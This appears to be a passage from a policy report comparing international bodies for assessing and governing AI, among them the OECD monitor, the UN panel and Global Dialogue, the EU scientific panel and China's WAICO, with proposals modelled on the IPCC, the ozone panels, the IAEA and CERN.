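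In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose of a drug is a hazard if a nurse notices in time, but an incident if the patient takes the drug and falls ill.

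The OECD's AI incident monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to scan news articles, group those about the same event and sort the events by type of harm. It finds examples that no government would have time to collect by hand. But it counts only what journalists report, so it misses harm that companies keep quiet, and a rising total could mean more harm or just more articles about AI.

The OECD gets some information directly from AI companies. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, through talks known as the Hiroshima process. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire, called the reporting framework, in which companies explain how they follow the code, including how they identify risks, protect their models from theft, handle incidents and help people recognise AI-generated content. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, in 2025.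 The OECD publishes the answers but does not check them, and companies can decline to take part.

The G7 updated the framework in May 2026, and it now draws on additional sources of data, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A month later, G7 leaders met in Évian, France, and had lunch with AI executives, but the texts they adopted did not mention the Hiroshima process. The scheme is voluntary, so companies have less reason to fill in a long questionnaire if heads of government seem to have lost interest.

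### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada tried to create a panel on AI like the UN's climate panel several years before the UN did. French President Emmanuel Macron suggested the idea in 2018, and that December the two countries announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The United States was the last G7 country to agree. American officials had worried that the body would be too bureaucratic and hold companies back. They changed their minds in May 2020, when Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented membership partly as a way to counter China.

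The body started work in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 founding members. The OECD hosted its secretariat, and centres in Montreal and Paris supported the experts. By the time it launched, it already differed from the original idea. Its experts ran projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, but did not produce a regular assessment of the science.

In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's own work on AI. The combined group had 44 member countries, including India and others outside the OECD, but not China. Less than three months later, governments agreed at the UN to create the scientific panel that France and Canada had once had in mind.

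### The EU's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act establishes a scientific panel of experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office and requires its members to be independent of AI developers. The Commission's rules allow up to 60 members.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning with reasons. It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which would bring stricter duties. The Act presumes systemic risk when developers use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model, but the panel could argue that a model trained with less computing power is just as dangerous.

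An alert allows the Commission to demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and, if necessary, require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. Under Article 90, the Commission "may" act on an alert but does not have to. The experts can also ask the Commission to request information from a company when they need it for their work. The UN panel has nothing comparable.

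It is unclear whether the panel has used this procedure. Article 90 does not require anyone to publish an alert, and the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026.

### Standards bodies

Standards bodies turn technical knowledge into requirements that companies can follow and auditors can check. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission have had a joint committee on AI since 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage the AI it builds or uses. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues in July 2026 counted the approval of the first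 of these standards among the summer's successes. The approval came late, and by then the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was meant to connect existing initiatives rather than replace them. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, called it a "dialogue of dialogues", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

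Accounts of the attendance differ widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives the lowest figure, 2,200 people from over 100 countries. Some of the difference may come from counting registrations, since Gill said more than 4,000 people had registered. Guterres spoke of 193 nations taking part, but by CADE's count about 30 UN members sent no delegation.

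The UN panel had an hour on the first morning to present its report. The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, spoke first, followed by one member from each of the seven working groups. According to the UN transcript, *Setting the Scene*, Bengio told governments that making policy recommendations would be "your role to play". But he also called the current path "seriously dangerous" and said that governments needed to "wake up". The presentation ended with the words "Please act".

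Government speeches immediately followed the presentation, with no time for questions. Ministers had three minutes each, and heads of state or government had five. The first four leaders, from Estonia, El Salvador, Georgia and Libya, set out their own priorities without mentioning the report. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, then thanked the panel and said its "useful report" would help leaders make the right choices. Governments had questioned the co-chairs in June, before the report came out.

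The programme also made it hard for small delegations to hear everything. According to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the discussions of safe and trustworthy AI and of human rights took place at the same time, so a country that sent one official could attend only one of them.

### Capacity-building or safety first

The organisers had spent six months consulting governments and others, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and campaigners, put safety first.

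One likely reason is that most countries do not develop leading AI models. Their immediate problem is a lack of computing power, data and trained staff. Indonesia's communications minister summed this up as "capacity before compliance", according to the United Nations' transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The minister for the Maldives said countries needed good data systems and capable institutions before AI could help them.

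The two aims overlap, because a country without trained staff cannot check whether an AI system is safe. But they also compete for limited money and attention, and training officials who buy software will not necessarily produce anyone who can evaluate an advanced model.

Guterres used the meeting to revive two of the advisory body's proposals that governments had left out of the 2025 resolution. He said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN-supported capacity-building network, and that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a global AI fund. He also called for a child safety pledge under which companies would test, before release, any AI system that children can use.

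### What the United States, the EU and China said

At a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's formal launch in September 2025, the United States opposed multilateral efforts to govern AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. It still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where she spoke about adopting AI and the economic growth it could bring. Richardson (2026), who attended, recorded in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* that Strickland wanted governments to treat industry as a full partner in shaping standards because companies often understand AI's development better than governments do.

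By then the US had become slightly more flexible, at least in tone. In June, a State Department official had said that the US opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

The EU gave the UN panel its strongest support. In its written statement, EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it argued that the political debate on AI was "outpacing the empirical one" and that governments were basing decisions on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. It wanted a scientific baseline to help prevent a "race to the bottom", in which countries pursue technical advances at any cost. Roberto Viola, the Commission official who spoke for the EU, gave a shorter version without either phrase.

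China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for a focus on capacity-building. He also said that countries have the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The remark fits the competition between China and the United States to supply AI to the rest of the world, though he did not name the United States.

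Strickland and Viola disagreed mainly about how far companies should lead and what limits they need, while Jia talked about access. The format did not require any of the three governments to defend its position against the panel's findings.

### The co-chairs' summary and the next meeting

The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

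- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so poorer countries need sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and especially the protection of children.
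- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Almost any government could accept these points, so the co-chairs could call them areas of convergence, but for the same reason they settle little. Guterres had asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of evaluating them. Neither is among the four areas, although safety was one of the meeting's themes.

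Governments have so far agreed to hold only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in 2027, and Gill gave the likely dates as 3 and 4 May. His office will take over coordination from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. He argued that the Dialogue "cannot be just one or two iterations", but governments would have to agree to extend it. If they don't, the UN panel could have a report ready in 2028 and no Dialogue at which to present it.

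### The AI summits

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. The Bletchley Park and Seoul summits led to the Safety Report and the Network. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Neither summit produced binding rules.

The series then changed direction. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France held an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. In Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J. D. Vance tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity", in the words of Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. Britain and the United States did not sign the Paris declaration.

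Kratsios, who had taken the United States into the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, led the US delegation to the summit in New Delhi in February 2026 as a White House adviser. He told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He said bureaucracies and centralised control would get in the way of adopting AI.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, so each host largely decides what the meeting is about and whom to invite. A later host can therefore treat the evidence on risks as a side issue.

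### The ITU's commission

In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its members, about 44 in all, include the leaders of Rwanda, Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. One of the Google representatives, James Manyika, co-chaired the UN advisory body. The ITU modelled the commission on an earlier one that it ran with UNESCO to promote broadband.

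The commission met for the first time on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. IISD reports that it also called for urgent action on trust and fair access. Unlike a scientific panel, executives can commit money, cloud services or training. But they also sell the products the commission promotes, so its statements are poor evidence about whether those products work or are safe.

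### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

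By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would keep working to get the organisation running, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (曹 and 孙, 2026). The organisation is therefore not yet fully operating.

The agreement provides for a decision-making council of members and a secretariat in Shanghai. SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO has three priorities: building capacity in developing countries, matching those that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work. Scientific assessment is not one of them, though the council can set up working groups and could presumably create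 a panel of experts. SESEC also asks whether members will adopt standards led by China.

Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion dismissed the organisation as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They noted that no Western country had joined and said there were few African participants, but SESEC's list has 13 African countries, ten of them original signatories. The founders have made few public promises, but many developing countries evidently thought the organisation worth signing up to.

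The members do not form a neat bloc either. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the Network. Kazakhstan signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of computer chips and minerals. Joining both sides' groups may make sense for a country that needs training, chips and investment.

### Have assessments changed what governments do?

The most convincing example comes from the OECD. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act defined AI with a list of programming techniques. The OECD revised its own definition in 2023, and EU lawmakers put very similar wording into the final Act, as a comparison of the drafts shows. A shared definition helps governments write compatible rules, but agreeing on it did not depend on new evidence about AI's dangers.

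The Safety Report may have influenced laws in California and China. Tanner and colleagues write that California's rules on reporting AI incidents, part of a 2025 law called SB 53, draw on the Safety Report and on a report that the state commissioned. Experts in the discussion also said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law and now shape how people there track risks. The experts spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge whether they were in a position to know. Similar categories could also reach a law through other research, or through officials who had read neither report.

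Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI while leading the Safety Report. Any similarities between the two texts may come from his advice, the evidence or the views of the many other people who worked on them.

The timing of an announcement can also wrongly suggest that a report influenced it. At the Global Dialogue, Germany announced plans for a national AI safety and security institute, six days after the UN panel wrote that such institutes could help countries build capacity. But the German minister did not credit the report, and a government is unlikely to have planned a new institute in less than a week.

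The United States has acted on similar concerns without relying on either assessment. In June 2026, a month before the UN panel published its findings, President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. His administration had declined to back that year's Safety Report and had voted against the panel.

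## What other bodies have been proposed, and what are they modelled on?

Most proposals for new international bodies on AI are modelled on one of three institutions: the UN's climate panel, which assesses research; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments have created bodies that do part of what researchers wanted from a climate panel for AI, but no one has created an AI inspectorate or a joint AI laboratory. Both would need access to companies' computing sites or models, and more money and legal backing than any existing body has.

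### How the climate panel writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) dates from 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports by assessing published research. A full assessment has three volumes, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis. IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out the procedure:

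1. Governments, observer organisations and the panel's bureau (its scientific leadership) nominate experts, who draft an outline. The member governments then agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. The same groups put forward possible authors. The bureau chooses among them for expertise, and for a balance of gender, region and previous experience with the panel.
3. The authors write a first draft, mainly from peer-reviewed research. Experts from anywhere in the world can apply to review it.
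4. The authors revise the draft and write a summary for policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both. At least two review editors for each chapter check that the authors consider every comment, and the panel eventually publishes the comments and the replies.
5. Governments comment once more on the summary and then meet to approve it. They accept the full volumes without negotiating the wording.

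Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists from 66 countries wrote a recent assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. A full assessment cycle takes six to seven years.

The most unusual step is approval of the summary, which usually takes a week. The IPCC (2018) defines approval as "detailed, line by line discussion and agreement". De Pryck watched the panel's meetings between 2014 and 2022 and describes the process in *Governmental Approval*. Delegates take each sentence in turn and raise objections, and the authors respond from a podium. If a few countries remain unhappy, they join the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sends the sentence to a separate group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. If that fails, the panel can record the disagreement, or governments can agree to delete the sentence.

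### What government approval achieves

Governments that have agreed to every line of the summaries by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change find it hard to dispute the science later in climate negotiations. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in court. The panel's reports fed into the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007. But global emissions kept rising for most of this period, so agreement on the science did not lead to enough action.

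Governments can also approve a text and then disown it. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, but asked the panel to record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate talks that December, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

The approval meeting affects what scientists write beforehand, because they may leave out points they expect a government to reject. In 2014, governments fought over a graph showing emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both had implications for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. John Broome, a philosopher and one of the authors, recalled that delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice that year. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides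 reached agreement the next day.

Governments can delay a report as well as edit it. Since 2024 they have failed to agree on when to publish the three volumes of the next assessment. Some want all three published in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing two of them after the review, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

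By October 2026, IPCC negotiators had narrowed the choice to four timetables (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). The last volume would appear in September 2028 on the fastest timetable and in July 2029 on the slowest. Governments have argued over this ten-month difference for well over two years. Those that favour a slower timetable have a practical argument, since the panel chose the authors only in August 2025.

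The October meeting also ended without a budget. On 4 December, weeks before the money was due to run out, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the panel's physical science group, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading". He said the work could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

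If governments gave an AI panel the same rules, the United States could object to any sentence about American companies, and China to any sentence about Chinese ones. Both governments would find the final text harder to dismiss, but it might contain much less.

### The biodiversity panel

Governments copied much of this design when they created the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. They choose its subjects and approve its summaries, as they do for the climate panel. In its best-known report, from 2019, IPBES estimated that about a million species face extinction.

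An IPBES assessment cycle takes about three years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Government approval therefore doesn't require a cycle of six or seven years, though several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in three.

The platform also developed a "conceptual framework", a common language for specialists who study nature in very different ways. Ho and colleagues recommend that an AI body write one too. The framework would help biologists, economists and computer scientists combine their findings, and governments could agree on it before they agreed on the size of any risk.

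### The ozone treaty's panels

The panels that assess damage to the ozone layer inform decisions more directly. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy ozone, mainly the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. At least every four years, the panels report to the treaty's members on the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and costs. Governments do not negotiate the reports line by line, and can focus on debating how to respond to the findings.

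Members can tighten the limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers without negotiating a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a chemical is harder, because countries must ratify the change.

In 1987 the members agreed to halve the production of the main CFCs. By 1992, as the evidence of ozone loss grew, they had decided to end it almost entirely in developed countries by 1996. A fund helps developing countries pay for the switch to other chemicals, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

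Ho and colleagues list the ozone science panel as a possible model for AI but do not discuss the treaty limits that make its findings so influential. A similar AI panel would need a treaty to report to, and governments would first have to agree on what to limit. For ozone, they could measure CFCs in tonnes, but AI has no equally good measure of danger. The closest existing equivalent is the EU's scientific panel, but its warnings carry legal weight only within the EU.

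### A commission on frontier AI

In 2023 Ho and colleagues proposed an intergovernmental "Commission on Frontier AI", citing the climate, biodiversity and ozone panels as models. The 11 researchers included Bengio and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The commission would assess subjects such as dangerous capabilities, the effect of regulation on innovation, and who benefits from AI. It would also hold conferences and publish research agendas, because there was so little research to assess.

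The proposal leaves open how much power governments should have. Ho and colleagues wanted a "clear buffer" between the experts and policymakers, but suggested that a commission concerned mainly with legitimacy might adopt line-by-line approval by governments. They also expected a trade-off in membership, since a panel that represents every region may have fewer specialists in the most advanced systems.

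They doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build a consensus. They wrote that AI might change so fast that governments would do better with nimbler, less authoritative panels. Governments have since tried both approaches. The Safety Report resembles the nimbler kind, and the UN panel is closer to the commission, though governments do not approve its reports.

### A conference that builds consensus

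Other researchers would rather leave governments out. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) proposed giving the job of building consensus to NeurIPS, an AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Bommasani argues that the Safety Report is good at gathering evidence and identifying where experts already agree, but that nobody has a process for bringing scientists closer together when they disagree.

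Bommasani suggested three inexpensive trials. A working group could meet throughout the year. The conference could invite papers that survey scientists' opinions or explain why studies conflict. It could also hold debates, and survey researchers before and after the conference to find out how far they agree on particular topics.

Two technical questions would make good subjects. One is which tests qualify as the "state of the art" methods that EU law requires companies to use on some models. The other is whether the amount of computing used to train a model is a good way to decide which models to regulate. Scientists disagree on both, but they could settle part of each question without deciding how strict the law should be.

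One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed, and reached one only through sustained effort. People who disagree about the size of a risk may still agree on how to measure it.

A bigger problem is that the conference depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and their staff attend in large numbers and help run it. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage these conflicts of interest much as it does when reviewing papers. But a company has far more at stake in a statement that could shape regulation than in a single paper. A conference also cannot commit any government to its conclusions.

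Bommasani may also be too confident in writing that the climate panel's scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the evidence. De Pryck agrees that governments can rarely change a statement without the authors' consent. But authors come under strong pressure to compromise, and governments can agree to delete a passage.

### Joint reports by AI institutes

National AI institutes could write an assessment together. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have recommended regular joint reports, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for treaties and other agreements. The institutes have an advantage over most academic experts because their staff test AI systems, sometimes before release. They can also already work together through the Network.

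The same access could make it harder to publish findings. A company may let an institute see its model only if the institute keeps some results secret, and a government office may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass a company from its own country. The Network's members did not name the models in their test of AI agents, which suggests that a joint report might be similarly cautious.

China's absence from the Network would be another weakness. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found that five Chinese institutions together do similar work. Existing members could invite specialists from these institutions to write or review chapters without first settling whether China should join.

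### Comparing models of risk

The climate panel compares projections from many research groups that build their own models. At a workshop on AI risk, some of the 22 experts saw the appeal of a body that would do the same for estimates of the harm AI might cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the obstacles such a body would face.

Researchers can't check a model of AI catastrophe risk against past cases, as they can with flood risk, because no AI catastrophe has happened. They can test parts of a model, for example by measuring how much AI helps novice hackers, but not whether its overall estimate is right. A panel that averaged several untested models might produce a precise figure that no one has good reason to trust.

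The experts also noted that the climate panel's need for consensus exposes it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates of the risk. AI developers and their governments would have similar reasons to play down the dangers. Participants generally agreed that researchers should update their estimates not only on fixed dates but also when the evidence changes, for example after a more capable model appears or someone documents a new kind of attack.

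### How AI differs from climate change

Speed is the most obvious difference. Even at the slower rate in the UN panel's report, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. Over the climate panel's six-year cycle, it would double about ten times, a roughly thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but a report written on that schedule would still be badly out of date. A panel can deal with much of this problem by publishing shorter reports more often, though this somewhat lowers the quality of review.

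Private data is harder to deal with. Climate scientists rely heavily on public weather stations and satellites, and groups in many countries can check one another's results. AI companies decide how much outsiders learn about their training data, unreleased models and customers. A faster schedule or a better choice of experts wouldn't change that. Someone would have to compel or persuade companies to disclose more.

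There is also less scientific consensus on AI than on climate change. Physicists have understood the basic greenhouse effect since the nineteenth century, but AI researchers have no comparable theory to predict what the next model will be able to do. A government that dislikes a finding on AI can usually get a respected scientist to dispute it. Ho and colleagues warned that an AI commission would lack a robust discipline, like climate science, to protect it from political interests.

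Seeking consensus can make this worse. Bommasani acknowledges the criticism that the climate panel may neglect extreme outcomes because experts agree most easily on expected ones. AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, so a panel that reported only what they all accepted might say least about the outcomes governments most need to prepare for.

Finally, every country produces greenhouse gases, but a few companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI models. This could make AI easier to govern, because an agreement between only two governments and perhaps a dozen companies could cover much of the most advanced work, but either government can stop such an agreement by refusing to join.

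In this respect AI is more like the ozone problem, where a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. But those companies could develop and sell substitutes. AI companies have no equivalent substitute, because the skills that make a model useful to a biologist or programmer can also make it useful to an attacker.

### An inspectorate modelled on the nuclear agency

Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956 and expanded its role through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries tell the agency what nuclear material they have. Inspectors check these reports by measuring the material, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

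The system makes it much harder to divert declared material to weapons without anyone noticing. It has been less reliable at finding what countries hide. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme that they had missed, and governments later gave the agency wider powers in countries that agreed to them.

Ho and colleagues proposed an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly check compliance. These checks could range from countries' own reports to inspections of large data centres. Earlier in 2023, OpenAI's leaders had suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most advanced AI.

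Scholefield and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for a treaty covering models trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. AI institutes would audit the models and their developers' security and risk management, and could pause development if they judged the risk unacceptable. None of the institutes in the Network has that power over companies in other members' countries.

Scholefield and colleagues review proposals to track computing power much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few companies make them. Under these proposals, chip makers would report their sales, and cloud companies would report customers who used more than a set amount of computing. Inspectors could compare these reports with what AI developers declared.

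Researchers do not agree on where to set the threshold, and the proposals in the review range from 10^21 to 10^25 calculations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Developers can also improve a model after its main training, or give it more computing power when people use it, and a threshold based on training alone would not account for this. According to Ho and colleagues, the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about tenfold every two years. If that continued, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later, and far more people could afford to train one.

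Another difference is that a trained model, unlike enriched uranium, is a set of files that a thief can copy and send abroad. An inspector who finds the original cannot be sure that there are no other copies. Inspectors also lack a dependable test of whether a model is dangerous. Britain's AI institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI treaty would face a political problem that the nuclear treaty avoids, because its inspectors would need to begin with those two countries. Each might fear that inspectors would reveal its secrets to the other, and that the other was cheating anyway.

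Aviation offers a less intrusive model. Countries can refuse flights from places that do not meet international safety standards, which gives governments a reason to comply. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for an organisation that would certify countries' regulation of AI in a similar way. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This could put pressure on a small country, but others might be unwilling to restrict trade with the United States and China because their markets are so large.

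### A laboratory modelled on CERN

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that no country wanted to pay for alone. Member countries contribute according to the size of their economies, and scientists from around the world use the equipment. Physicists there discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

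Ho and colleagues suggested an "AI Safety Project" on this scale. It would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models so they could find ways to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Companies may invest too little in this research because their competitors also benefit from it.

Others want a joint laboratory to build the most powerful models. Under one of the plans that Scholefield and colleagues review, only an international laboratory could train models using more than 10^23 calculations, while another plan sets the limit at 10^24. These plans would end the race between companies by taking away their main business, so they would need a much stronger treaty than a research project would.

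Physicists went to CERN because it had machines they could not use elsewhere. In AI, companies already have the best equipment and many of the best researchers. Ho and colleagues worried that a separate laboratory would draw safety specialists away from the companies building new systems, so they suggested letting people work for both.

Companies would also hesitate to hand over models that a rival or a government might steal. Ho and colleagues point out that much of the work does not require companies to hand them over. Researchers can develop tests by using a model as a customer would. Those who study a model's internal workings need its underlying files, but an older model is often enough.

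CERN's commitment to openness would be difficult for an AI laboratory to copy. Everyone benefits when it publishes a way to prevent misuse, but the details of how to bypass a safeguard may help attackers first. The laboratory would need rules on secrecy, and its members would have to trust one another to keep them.

### What the new bodies would need

| Proposed body | Treaty | Access | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
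| A commission like the climate panel | Not essential; the UN General Assembly could change the UN panel's terms | Published research, though company data would improve its reports | Staff, review rounds and regular meetings of governments |
| Panels like those for ozone | Yes, with limits that members can tighten | Reliable figures on whatever the treaty limits | Experts, and help for poorer countries to comply |
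| Joint reports by AI institutes | No | Permission to share and publish test results | Mostly the time of existing staff |
| An AI inspectorate | Yes, and it would need the United States and China | Data centres, records of chip sales, models and security systems | Inspectors and secure equipment in several countries |
| A joint safety laboratory | Probably, or another lasting agreement on funding | Advanced models and, for some work, their underlying files | Computing power, and pay that competes with companies' |

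The laboratory would probably cost the most. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. If the cost of training a leading AI model keeps growing at the rate the Safety Report found, a single training run could cost more than that within about two years. A laboratory that studied companies' models instead of training its own would cost much less.

### Proposals in 2026

Calls for a stronger body became more prominent late in 2026. In September, a candidate to succeed Guterres called for governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

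On 23 November Guterres told an AI safety summit in Barbados that governments should create a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks by the following year. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) paraphrases him as wanting "independent, credible oversight" to support the framework. The phrase could mean inspectors with legal powers, or only experts who review companies' reports. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to act on the proposal.

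AI executives disagree about how fast to go. According to The Brussels Times, people with ties to OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic want development to slow down, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Those who support a slowdown don't necessarily support an international inspectorate. In September, President Trump brought together top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on companies regulating themselves.

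Researchers also disagree about whether inspection could work. Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can limit the development and release of advanced AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Both views may be right if inspectors can monitor a few enormous data centres but not the copies and smaller models that follow.

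Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted a more modest body for AI, similar to the system NASA runs in the United States for reporting aviation safety problems. That system was set up because companies were reluctant to share information directly with regulators. The AI body would be independent of both government and industry. It could start without a treaty or inspectors, but companies would probably want legal protection before they reported their own mistakes.

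## How independent are these bodies?

No government approves the UN panel's findings, and its members promise to take no instructions from anyone outside the UN. The panel's safeguards against conflicts of interest are weaker. Four members work for large US technology companies, and the UN does not appear to publish members' declarations of interest. The UN office that coordinates the panel's staff also has its own policy agenda. There is no public evidence that anyone has improperly influenced a finding, but outsiders have few ways to check. The Safety Report and the Network depend more openly on governments.

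### Governments

The members of the UN panel are "experts on mission", a legal status they share with the UN's human rights rapporteurs and members of its International Law Commission. The status comes with some legal immunities and a code of conduct, the UN's *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties* (2002). Each expert signs a declaration promising to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view" and to take no instructions from any government or other outside source. Experts may not accept gifts, honours or pay from a government for their UN work, and they generally may not pass on unpublished information they learn through it.

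These rules work best against direct orders. If a ministry told a member to get a sentence removed, the member would have to refuse and could cite the declaration. But a scientist paid by the state can often guess, without being told, which findings would be unwelcome at home. The UN cannot protect that scientist's job or laboratory budget.

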